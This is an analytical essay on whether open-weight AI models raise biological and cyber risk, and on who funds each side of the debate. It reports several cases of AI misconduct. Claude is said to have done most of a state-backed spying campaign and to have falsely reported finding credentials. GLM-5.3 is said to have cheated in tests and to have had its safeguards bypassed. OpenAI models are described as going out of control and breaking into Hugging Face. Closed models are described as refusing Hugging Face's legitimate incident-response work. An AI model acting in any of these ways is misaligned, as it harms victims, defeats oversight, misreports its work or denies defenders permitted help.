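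Reflection AI gave Beam its lowest biological risk rating, "Limited", which under the company's rules means that a model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". This is a form of marginal risk, since an attacker who cannot get Beam can download Kimi K3. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the danger can grow substantially even though each release seems to add little. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. After ten releases, an attack would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, though every developer could have truthfully said that its own model added little. Comparing each new model with the same internet baseline would show the total increase.

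Reflection AI has an interest in finding its open model safe, just as Anthropic has an interest in finding that its closed model needs strict safeguards. Each company designed its own trials and chose its own thresholds.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Some of the most important evidence is not public. In 2023 Anthropic said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing quickly. Anthropic did not say how small the effect was, or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's findings the best evidence the policy paper cited, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could examine the evidence.

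Dario Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that, unless companies took precautions, there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack in two to three years. Three years later, public trials have not shown that ability. Novices with the models of mid-2025 did not do significantly better in the laboratory than novices without them, and trained biologists with Mythos Preview still wrote flawed plans. Amodei was right that the models would get much better at biology, and he warned of a substantial risk, not a certainty. But as a prediction, his testimony now looks too early by some margin.

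Researchers have a good reason to keep some of their evidence secret. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, a SecureBio employee said that people who work on biological risk have often come to their views partly through evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that this makes mistakes harder to correct, since someone who has misunderstood a secret example will still be convinced by it. 1a3orn replied that an organization that wants new laws on the basis of secret information must be especially careful about its public reasoning, funding and possible biases, and suggested that it pay people who disagree with it to check its work.

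Secrecy is a more lasting problem in biology than in computer security. A company that finds a software flaw can reveal the details once developers have fixed it. Nobody can fix the human body in the same way, so researchers may never be able to reveal a dangerous biological method. The public then has to rely on the judgment of people who have seen it.

Researchers can still publish a good deal. Hong and colleagues described their participants, tasks, measures and results after a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication. A company could do the same and let government scientists with security clearance examine the plans its participants wrote. Reflection AI published its participants' scores but left several important items out of its grading rubric so that nobody could use the rubric as a guide. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot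 tell whether a score of 56 was close to a workable plan.

The companies lack some of the evidence too. Anthropic said in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict the information. It was also not sure how test results translated into real-world help. Fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks are known, according to Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's CSET, so researchers cannot easily find out which obstacle usually stops people. If someone used an open model to plan an attack and it failed, nobody might ever know. That is why *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence that open models are safe.

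The owners of closed models have records of how people use them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked these conversations although no law required it to. The cases are some of the first public evidence that trained scientists use chatbots for such work, which the experts Transformer interviewed thought was the greater danger. The cases do not show that any of the scientists meant harm. Ordinary research on diseases can look very similar, and only Anthropic has the conversations.

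## Have open models made cyberattacks worse?

Cyberattacks happen every day, so we can compare the warnings with real events, whereas biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to rely on tests and trials. By late 2026 the best open models could do much of what had alarmed people about Claude Mythos Preview in April. But the best-documented attacks carried out by AI used closed models.

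### The spying campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organizations. They got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, or secret information that was in fact public.

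Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published any *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them. Security companies routinely publish such traces, which help defenders far more than attackers, so the usual excuse that the information is too dangerous to release is weak here. Anthropic also named no victims, and nobody outside the company could check the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

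US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone, so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that LeCun was reportedly preparing to leave Meta at the time.

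LeCun was right that the evidence was thin, but the report would have been a strange way to attack open models, because the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model and its safeguards had failed to stop them. Anthropic recommended that security teams use AI for defence and that developers improve their safeguards. It did not ask for limits on open weights. The advice to use AI for defence could help Anthropic sell Claude, so the report fits the charge of marketing better than the charge of regulatory capture.

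Supporters of closed models can also cite the case. Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which the publisher of a downloaded model could not have done. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, there might have been no report, so a list of known cases will make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are.

Later events made Anthropic's account more plausible, though they did not confirm its details. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services, lists some of these events in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). They include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reports that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August.

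### How far behind are open models?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months at hacking (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared them using the group's Cyber ECI, an index that puts models' hacking ability on a single scale. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models of March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

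The British AI Security Institute makes its own estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found a shorter lag than through most of 2025. In December the institute tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and concluded that the gap had broadly held since the summer (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

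| Estimate | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | Leading models of the time | 6–10 months at hacking |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months at hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months at hacking |
| AI Security Institute, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months at hacking, from the release of Claude Mythos 5 to that of Kimi's weights |
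| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days in general ability |

These estimates use different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The danger can still grow if the lag stays steady, because open and closed models are both improving. The institute uses the lag to anticipate when an ability will be available without the protections a closed developer can apply. According to The Decoder, it has also warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

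A high score may also overstate a model's skill, because cheating can inflate it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests. A model that ignores rules to reach a goal is also worrying.

Anthropic published its own study of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September, a month before its prospectus. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could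 do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

The company was warning about a rival's free product while preparing to sell shares, as critics would expect. But others had reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking or biology tasks it received.

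Anthropic's comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems, because better refusals would mainly have stopped people who use GLM-5.3 through a website or lack the skill to modify the model.

### Which kind of model would an attacker choose?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in July that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because staff at the companies that run them watch for abuse and block it. He added in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that attackers can make an open model more useful than a closed one by removing its safety training and teaching it more about hacking.

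The 2025 spying campaign is a counterexample, since a well-resourced group chose a closed model despite the risk of discovery. But open models were further behind then, and attackers have less reason to take that risk once an open model is good enough for the job. This is probably the best argument that open models will matter more in future attacks than in past ones.

Saxe took the danger seriously, and titled another essay *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, but he opposed restricting either kind of model. He pointed out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software with AI before releasing it. He thought the outcome would depend on who adopts the new tools fastest. Skilled hackers could already break into almost any organization, so defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do.

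That argument is reasonable for large technology companies, but less convincing for a hospital or a small town that takes months to install an update, because its systems stay vulnerable until then.

Governments had begun to plan for the spread of these abilities. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote that the agencies seemed to believe nobody could keep AI's hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer, and agreed with them.

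### Can a developer leave the hacking out?

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. The AI Security Institute found in December that, even with the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

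It is not surprising that so much of the skill remained, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Moonshot's customers want a model that repairs programs well, and a developer could remove more of the skill only by making the model worse at programming.

Filtering could still be more durable than refusals. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out, whereas a filtered model would have to be taught what it never learned. It is uncertain how hard that would be. According to The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's programming entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the model also got better at finding and exploiting flaws. A well-funded group might therefore restore much of what Moonshot removed. To find out, Moonshot or an outside tester would have to fine-tune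 the filtered model on attack material and retest it.

The two Chinese companies' caution is also evidence about the warnings. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could test them for safety, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability through filtering. Both built their reputations by giving models away, so they had no reason to invent a danger that counts against open weights. They may have been trying to avoid American sanctions, and a delay can also be profitable. On a podcast with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Florian Brand observed that developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before publishing the weights (Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). But a belief that the danger was real explains Moonshot's filtering slightly better than either of these motives, because the filtering made the product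 permanently worse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. The company wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that the intruder had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

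Hugging Face used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. Its staff first tried closed models, but the log was full of real attack material, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the intruder's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company.

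At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own AI. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had gone out of control. Fortune (2026) reported that the models that had refused to help with the defence were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

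So American closed models had carried out the attack and obstructed the response, and a Chinese open model had helped to clean up. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks quickly responded to the refusals by writing that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

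The incident is good evidence that open models help defenders, and that safeguards have drawbacks that their owners tend not to mention. That month would also have been a bad time to frighten American companies away from Chinese models, as some officials were considering. But Sacks's conclusion goes too far. Attackers can also give a task to a Chinese model without being refused, and SaferAI had been troubled by the same lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

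Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more careful than Sacks. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before an attack. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by checking who its customers are and lifting the restrictions for defenders, as Anthropic had done for its Glasswing partners. That would not help a company that cannot send its data to an outside provider, or one that has to wait for approval during an attack.

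The case also gives only limited support for publishing the best models, because GLM-5.2 could read the log even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### Black October

A burst of serious security problems became public on 21 and 22 October 2026, and people on X began calling the month "Black October". The worst known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that they were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that the developers scheduled emergency fixes after details leaked. Attackers soon used them against equipment made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

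A flaw in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code, received the maximum severity rating of 10 and affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years*, 2026). In *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), the software developer Silcock listed several more problems from the same week, including Linux flaws that someone had accidentally posted in the wrong group chat.

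GLM-5.3's weights had been public for well over a month, early enough to have played a part in these incidents. Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until November, which was too late. The public accounts of the PHP and GitLab flaws do not establish that an open model found them or helped anyone exploit them.

Two other cases have a clearer connection to AI. Both appear in Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), a summary of a newsletter that AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication, so they need some caution. A researcher said that Claude, a closed model, had broken the badly chosen encryption keys of the Indian company eMudhra in a single request. Microsoft blamed a break-in at the software company ConnectWise on a China-aligned group that had used an open-source framework for running AI hacking agents. Such a framework is separate from the model it runs, and attackers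 can often connect it to either an open or a closed model.

Even a clear rise in reported flaws would not show that attacks had become worse, because defenders may have found the flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI had been helping defenders search for flaws all year. But publishing a flaw also starts a race between people installing the fix and people exploiting the flaw, as happened in the Palo Alto Networks case.

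Epoch AI published better evidence about open models a week later. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the period between Firefox's developers publishing a fix and users receiving it. They used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this, so the worry is that a criminal who could not hire an expert might well be able to spend $1,000.

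This was a controlled study in which the researchers attacked nobody. It shows that an open model can shorten the time defenders have to act, but it doesn't show how often criminals use one that way. It also suggests sending fixes to users sooner after they are published, a remedy that requires no limits on open weights.

### Nathan Lambert reconsiders

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has described himself as "one of open models' biggest advocates". When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that critics of open models were reducing many unknowns to one simple policy that could leave defenders less prepared. He found the case harder than earlier alarms, because the world's software really was weak, while the biological danger had been more hypothetical. In June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A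 Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) called open source safe and secure.

In early autumn he went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought a leaked Mythos would have sped up an existing trend in security incidents without creating a new kind of danger. He also said that opponents of open weights had in effect made a testable prediction that current open models would cripple computer systems in a way nobody had seen before.

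Black October followed, and on 30 October Lambert (2026) asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether he still believed this. He first checked whether people had really predicted a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought both had exaggerated. He found Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, and said the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

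He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. His main concession was that the word "fine" understated this for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He said he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had discussed the danger sensibly. He also admitted that he was not a security expert and was nervous about his position.

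But he largely stood by what he had written. Critical flaws were appearing much faster, but people were also fixing them. He took a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working. He used Epoch AI's Firefox study to argue that an exploit is only one step towards harm, since an attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website. He also believed that open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance, and that people are good at muddling through. While he was writing, news arrived of a possible theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he thought the cryptocurrency industry had been hacked too often to be a good indicator.

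Lambert's original argument also has a problem unrelated to Black October. He took the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release as evidence that releasing Mythos openly in April would have led to more security incidents, but not to a disaster. In April, however, nobody had yet fixed the flaws that Anthropic's partners later found, whereas GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had worked on them for months. As with GPT-2, the quiet could mean that the danger was small or that the delay worked, and Anthropic cannot show how many attacks the head start prevented.

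A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and successful spies avoid notice for much longer. Lambert was right, though, that some warnings implied a sudden disaster, and no such disaster had followed GLM-5.3 by the end of October. The prediction that break-ins would increase steadily is still untested, because few victims learn which model an attacker used.

In a discussion with readers on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that he had never thought the very best models should be open, and that in some cases openness was "riskier now than before". He expected the bad period for security to pass once programmers everywhere use powerful AI and write software with fewer flaws. A reader saw no evidence of this, because defenders have to keep fixing every flaw in constantly changing software, while an attacker needs to find only one.

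## Who pays for safety advocacy, and who pays for its opponents?

The 2023 papers on AI and biological weapons lacked a comparison with a search engine. Most of the groups that wrote or cited them had also received money from the same foundation, and critics suspect that it bought the conclusion. Defenders of open weights have backers too, some of them much richer, and in 2026 both sides spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections.

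### Open Philanthropy and the biology papers

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been one of the largest funders of work on the dangers of advanced AI. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn traced the organization's grants to work cited in the policy paper on open models.

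| Recipient | Connection to the policy paper | Grants 1a3orn found |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published it | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the same chatbot experiment in a paper of its own | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of that experiment | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Produced a statement on AI and biosecurity that the paper cited | $500,000 |
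| One researcher | Wrote an overview of how AI might help people misuse biology | $77,000 |

These grants total about $11 million. Most went to whole organizations that do many other things, so only a small part can have paid for work on open models.

1a3orn offered two explanations. In the innocent one, Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and paid for experiments to find out. The researchers failed to include a control group, and policy groups then cited the results as stronger evidence than they were. In the other, Open Philanthropy wanted a ban on powerful open models and got research that was just good enough to cite in a footnote. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie between the two, because organizations rarely act with a single clear purpose.

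Some people who replied to the essay had received money from Open Philanthropy. One had worked for a year and a half at a research organization it funded, and could remember the foundation suggesting only one project. The commenter said the staff otherwise chose their own subjects, and guessed that nobody at Open Philanthropy had asked for research on open models and biology.

That is a good answer to the charge of bribery, but a donor can influence a field without asking for particular conclusions. If it gives money mainly to people who already think open models are dangerous, it will get alarming papers from researchers who write freely and believe what they write. 1a3orn accepted that a less deliberate version of events was plausible.

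The foundation also paid for work that cast doubt on the warnings. Smith, another commenter, cited foundation-funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that controlling access to AI would do little to reduce it. The foundation had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a researcher had argued that developing a working weapon is a far bigger obstacle than learning the basic science. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. A month later, RAND published the results of its trial, which found that AI made no significant difference to attack plans.

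This makes it hard to believe that the foundation paid only for alarming results. It fits better with a bias in what people read and cited. 1a3orn found no mention of the Oxford paper on the two online forums where people concerned about AI risk discuss such research, though it should have been welcome news there. Another reader suggested that AI researchers had trusted the biologists and repeated their headline results because biology was outside their field. A donor is partly responsible for a field where that happens, but it could also happen in a field without a donor.

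### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, also had a funded fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

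The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy.

Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies how to audit AI systems, told Politico that the foundation's network was pushing for a licensing regime that only some companies could cope with. The New American, a conservative magazine, quotes her as saying that such a regime "concentrates existing monopolies". Her objection connects the charge that a donor funds the warnings with the charge that big companies benefit from the resulting rules.

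The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, and he later went to work there. Moskovitz, whose money paid for warnings about AI, was among Anthropic's first investors, so he owned part of a company that might gain from those warnings. However, he was giving away most of his fortune and had little use for the profit.

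Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, but only until Horizon could become a legal entity and pay the fellows itself. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing them. He also argued that rules for frontier models would fall on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give smaller developers an advantage.

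Levine's point about separation is weaker than it sounds, because an organization that relied on one donor to get started knows what that donor cares about. Raji's objection was a prediction, though, so we can compare it with what the senators did. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published their AI policy plan. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research, and it did not propose licences. Blumenthal's proposal never became law. If the fellows were there to get a licensing regime, they failed, though they may still have influenced which risks the senators took seriously.

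For comparison, Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. A fellow working in a senator's office may well have more influence than a visiting lobbyist, but the companies could pay for many lobbying visits.

### SecureBio and OpenAI's money

By 2026 AI companies had become important funders of research on biological risk. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million that year. This was about twelve times the total 1a3orn had found in Open Philanthropy grants to SecureBio in 2023.

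The money was for SecureBio's detection division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. But SecureBio also has an AI division that tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for knowledge of dangerous biology. The foundation and OpenAI have almost the same board, so the AI division might go easy on OpenAI's models in the hope of more money for its colleagues. A staff member who had worked on the grant discussed this conflict publicly when SecureBio announced the grant.

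SecureBio had tried to prevent this by giving the two divisions separate leaders and budgets, and the grant gave OpenAI no control over what anyone published. The staff member thought the best evidence was that the AI division's leaders had published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5 in April, even though they knew about the grant and it was still undecided. On several tests, the model had appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then answered a closely related one, giving the user much the same information.

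That is a real test because SecureBio had money to lose, but it is only one case, and SecureBio chose to tell us about it. The staff member worried less about open pressure than about slowly becoming more generous without anyone noticing, and asked readers to point out anything unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies also usually pay SecureBio to test their models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. This gives the AI division a more direct reason to please them than the grant does.

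The original funding charge assumed that the money came from donors who wanted to hear about danger. A company about to release a model usually wants to hear that it is safe enough, so if company money biases SecureBio's tests, they will probably find too little danger in its funders' models. But whoever pays, an organization that tests for biological risk has more work when people believe the risk is serious.

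### What the defenders of open weights gain

Most of the companies that signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights had a financial reason to sign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) notes that Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by making the chips that AI runs on. Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, but cheap models are good for its business. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a closed model, with $40 covering the computing and $60 going to the model's owner. If the customer switches to a free model that works as well, the same $100 will buy two and a half times as much computing. Nvidia also does better with thousands of customers than with a few large ones that can bargain over prices or design their own chips.

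Meta earns its money from advertising and was not selling access to its Llama models, so it gave up little revenue by giving them away. It did so partly to avoid ever depending on a competitor's models. Mistral sells services built around its open models, so a ban on such models would remove the basis of much of its business. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and in many start-ups that would have to pay more for AI if free models disappeared.

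LeCun's financial interests have changed since 2023. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He has long argued that language models are a dead end and that people therefore exaggerate their dangers. That argument now helps him attract investors, but he was making it years before he had a company to promote, so the company cannot be the reason he believes it. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who was worried about AI before anyone offered a grant.

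Financial interests also don't divide neatly into two camps. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, whose chief executive declined to join Nvidia's letter eight months later. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and Mistral. A large investor can do well whether open or closed models win, and its public position may reflect only which of its investments it thinks most need help.

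### The election money of 2026

Most of the money we can trace went into the November 2026 congressional elections. Much of it passed through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits that campaign on political issues usually don't. Both sides used both kinds of group.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted light regulation under one national law that would override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wanted stronger safeguards. According to Citation Needed, researcher Molly White's publication, each network has a main super PAC, another for Democrats and a third for Republicans.

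| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Money raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | $80 million by the end of June, according to its nonprofit |
| Spent on Alex Bores's campaign for Congress | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

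*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) takes its figures for Leading the Future's donors from federal filings. Those gifts account for nearly all of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed lists for the network's main super PAC. The network, which presented itself as the voice of American innovation, therefore got almost all its disclosed money from three households, two in venture capital and one at OpenAI.

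NOTUS reported that the network announced $125 million for the second half of 2025, while the main super PAC's filing for the year showed $50.3 million. The larger figure included nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. It may also have included promised donations, since Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been expected to give another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to do so.

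Public First's finances are no easier to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a gift can still free up other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $40 million and plans to spend half on elections and half on advertisements about policy. If a company gives it $20 million for policy alone, the nonprofit can move its own $20 million from policy to elections, doubling its election budget without breaking the condition. Nobody outside Public First can tell whether anything like this happened.

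The most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic primary in New York in June. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier model safety, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) called this hardly a win for the people who had paid to beat Bores.

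After that, Leading the Future spent mostly in seats where the result was not in doubt. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The network still had just over $20 million at the end.

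Estimates of the totals differ. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by super PACs concerned with AI up to 6 November, of which the industry's side spent $27.9 million and groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million. Citation Needed puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million and Leading the Future's spending at $37.6 million. On either count, the side asking for rules spent more. Much of its money came from people in the AI industry, and Hashim and Irwin report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the donors. Gage's $44.4 million also includes spending by groups that campaign on jobs and data centres, whose supporters may not care much about biological weapons.

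White told WYSU (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The donations partly support her view, and they are hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. If closed developers wanted regulation to hold back open models, OpenAI's president should have funded the same candidates as Anthropic, but he paid to defeat them. The two networks' stated aims concerned how strict the rules should be and whether states could write their own, and open weights were not the main issue.

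Anthropic still stood to gain something. It said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums against regulation. We would expect that statement from a sincere company, but also from one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

### What drug trials show about sponsors

We know more about how sponsors influence results in medicine than in any other field, because drug companies pay for a large share of the trials of their own products. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the available comparisons in a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a drug or device worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug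 found that it worked, we would expect about 64 percent of the manufacturer's studies to find the same.

This effect is moderate, since most of the favourable results in that example would have been favourable whoever had paid. It is also hard to detect from a single study, because the company-funded trials did no worse on the usual quality checks and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

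Much of the bias seems to come from decisions made before a trial starts, such as what to compare the drug with. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In about 90 percent of the company-funded trials, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Different companies' trials could show that olanzapine was better than risperidone, risperidone better than quetiapine, and quetiapine better than olanzapine. A company can get such results honestly, for example by giving the competing drug at a less suitable dose.

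The 2023 biology experiments had no search-engine groups, which was a problem of this kind. Experience in medicine suggests looking for bias in a study's design before asking whether anyone changed the data.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to trials of AI and biology. The Cochrane figures come from thousands of studies, whereas there are perhaps a dozen of these trials, and few test the same thing. A drug company also earns money if its trial succeeds, while Open Philanthropy earns nothing if a chatbot turns out to be dangerous. It might, however, be embarrassed to learn that it had spent years on a false alarm.

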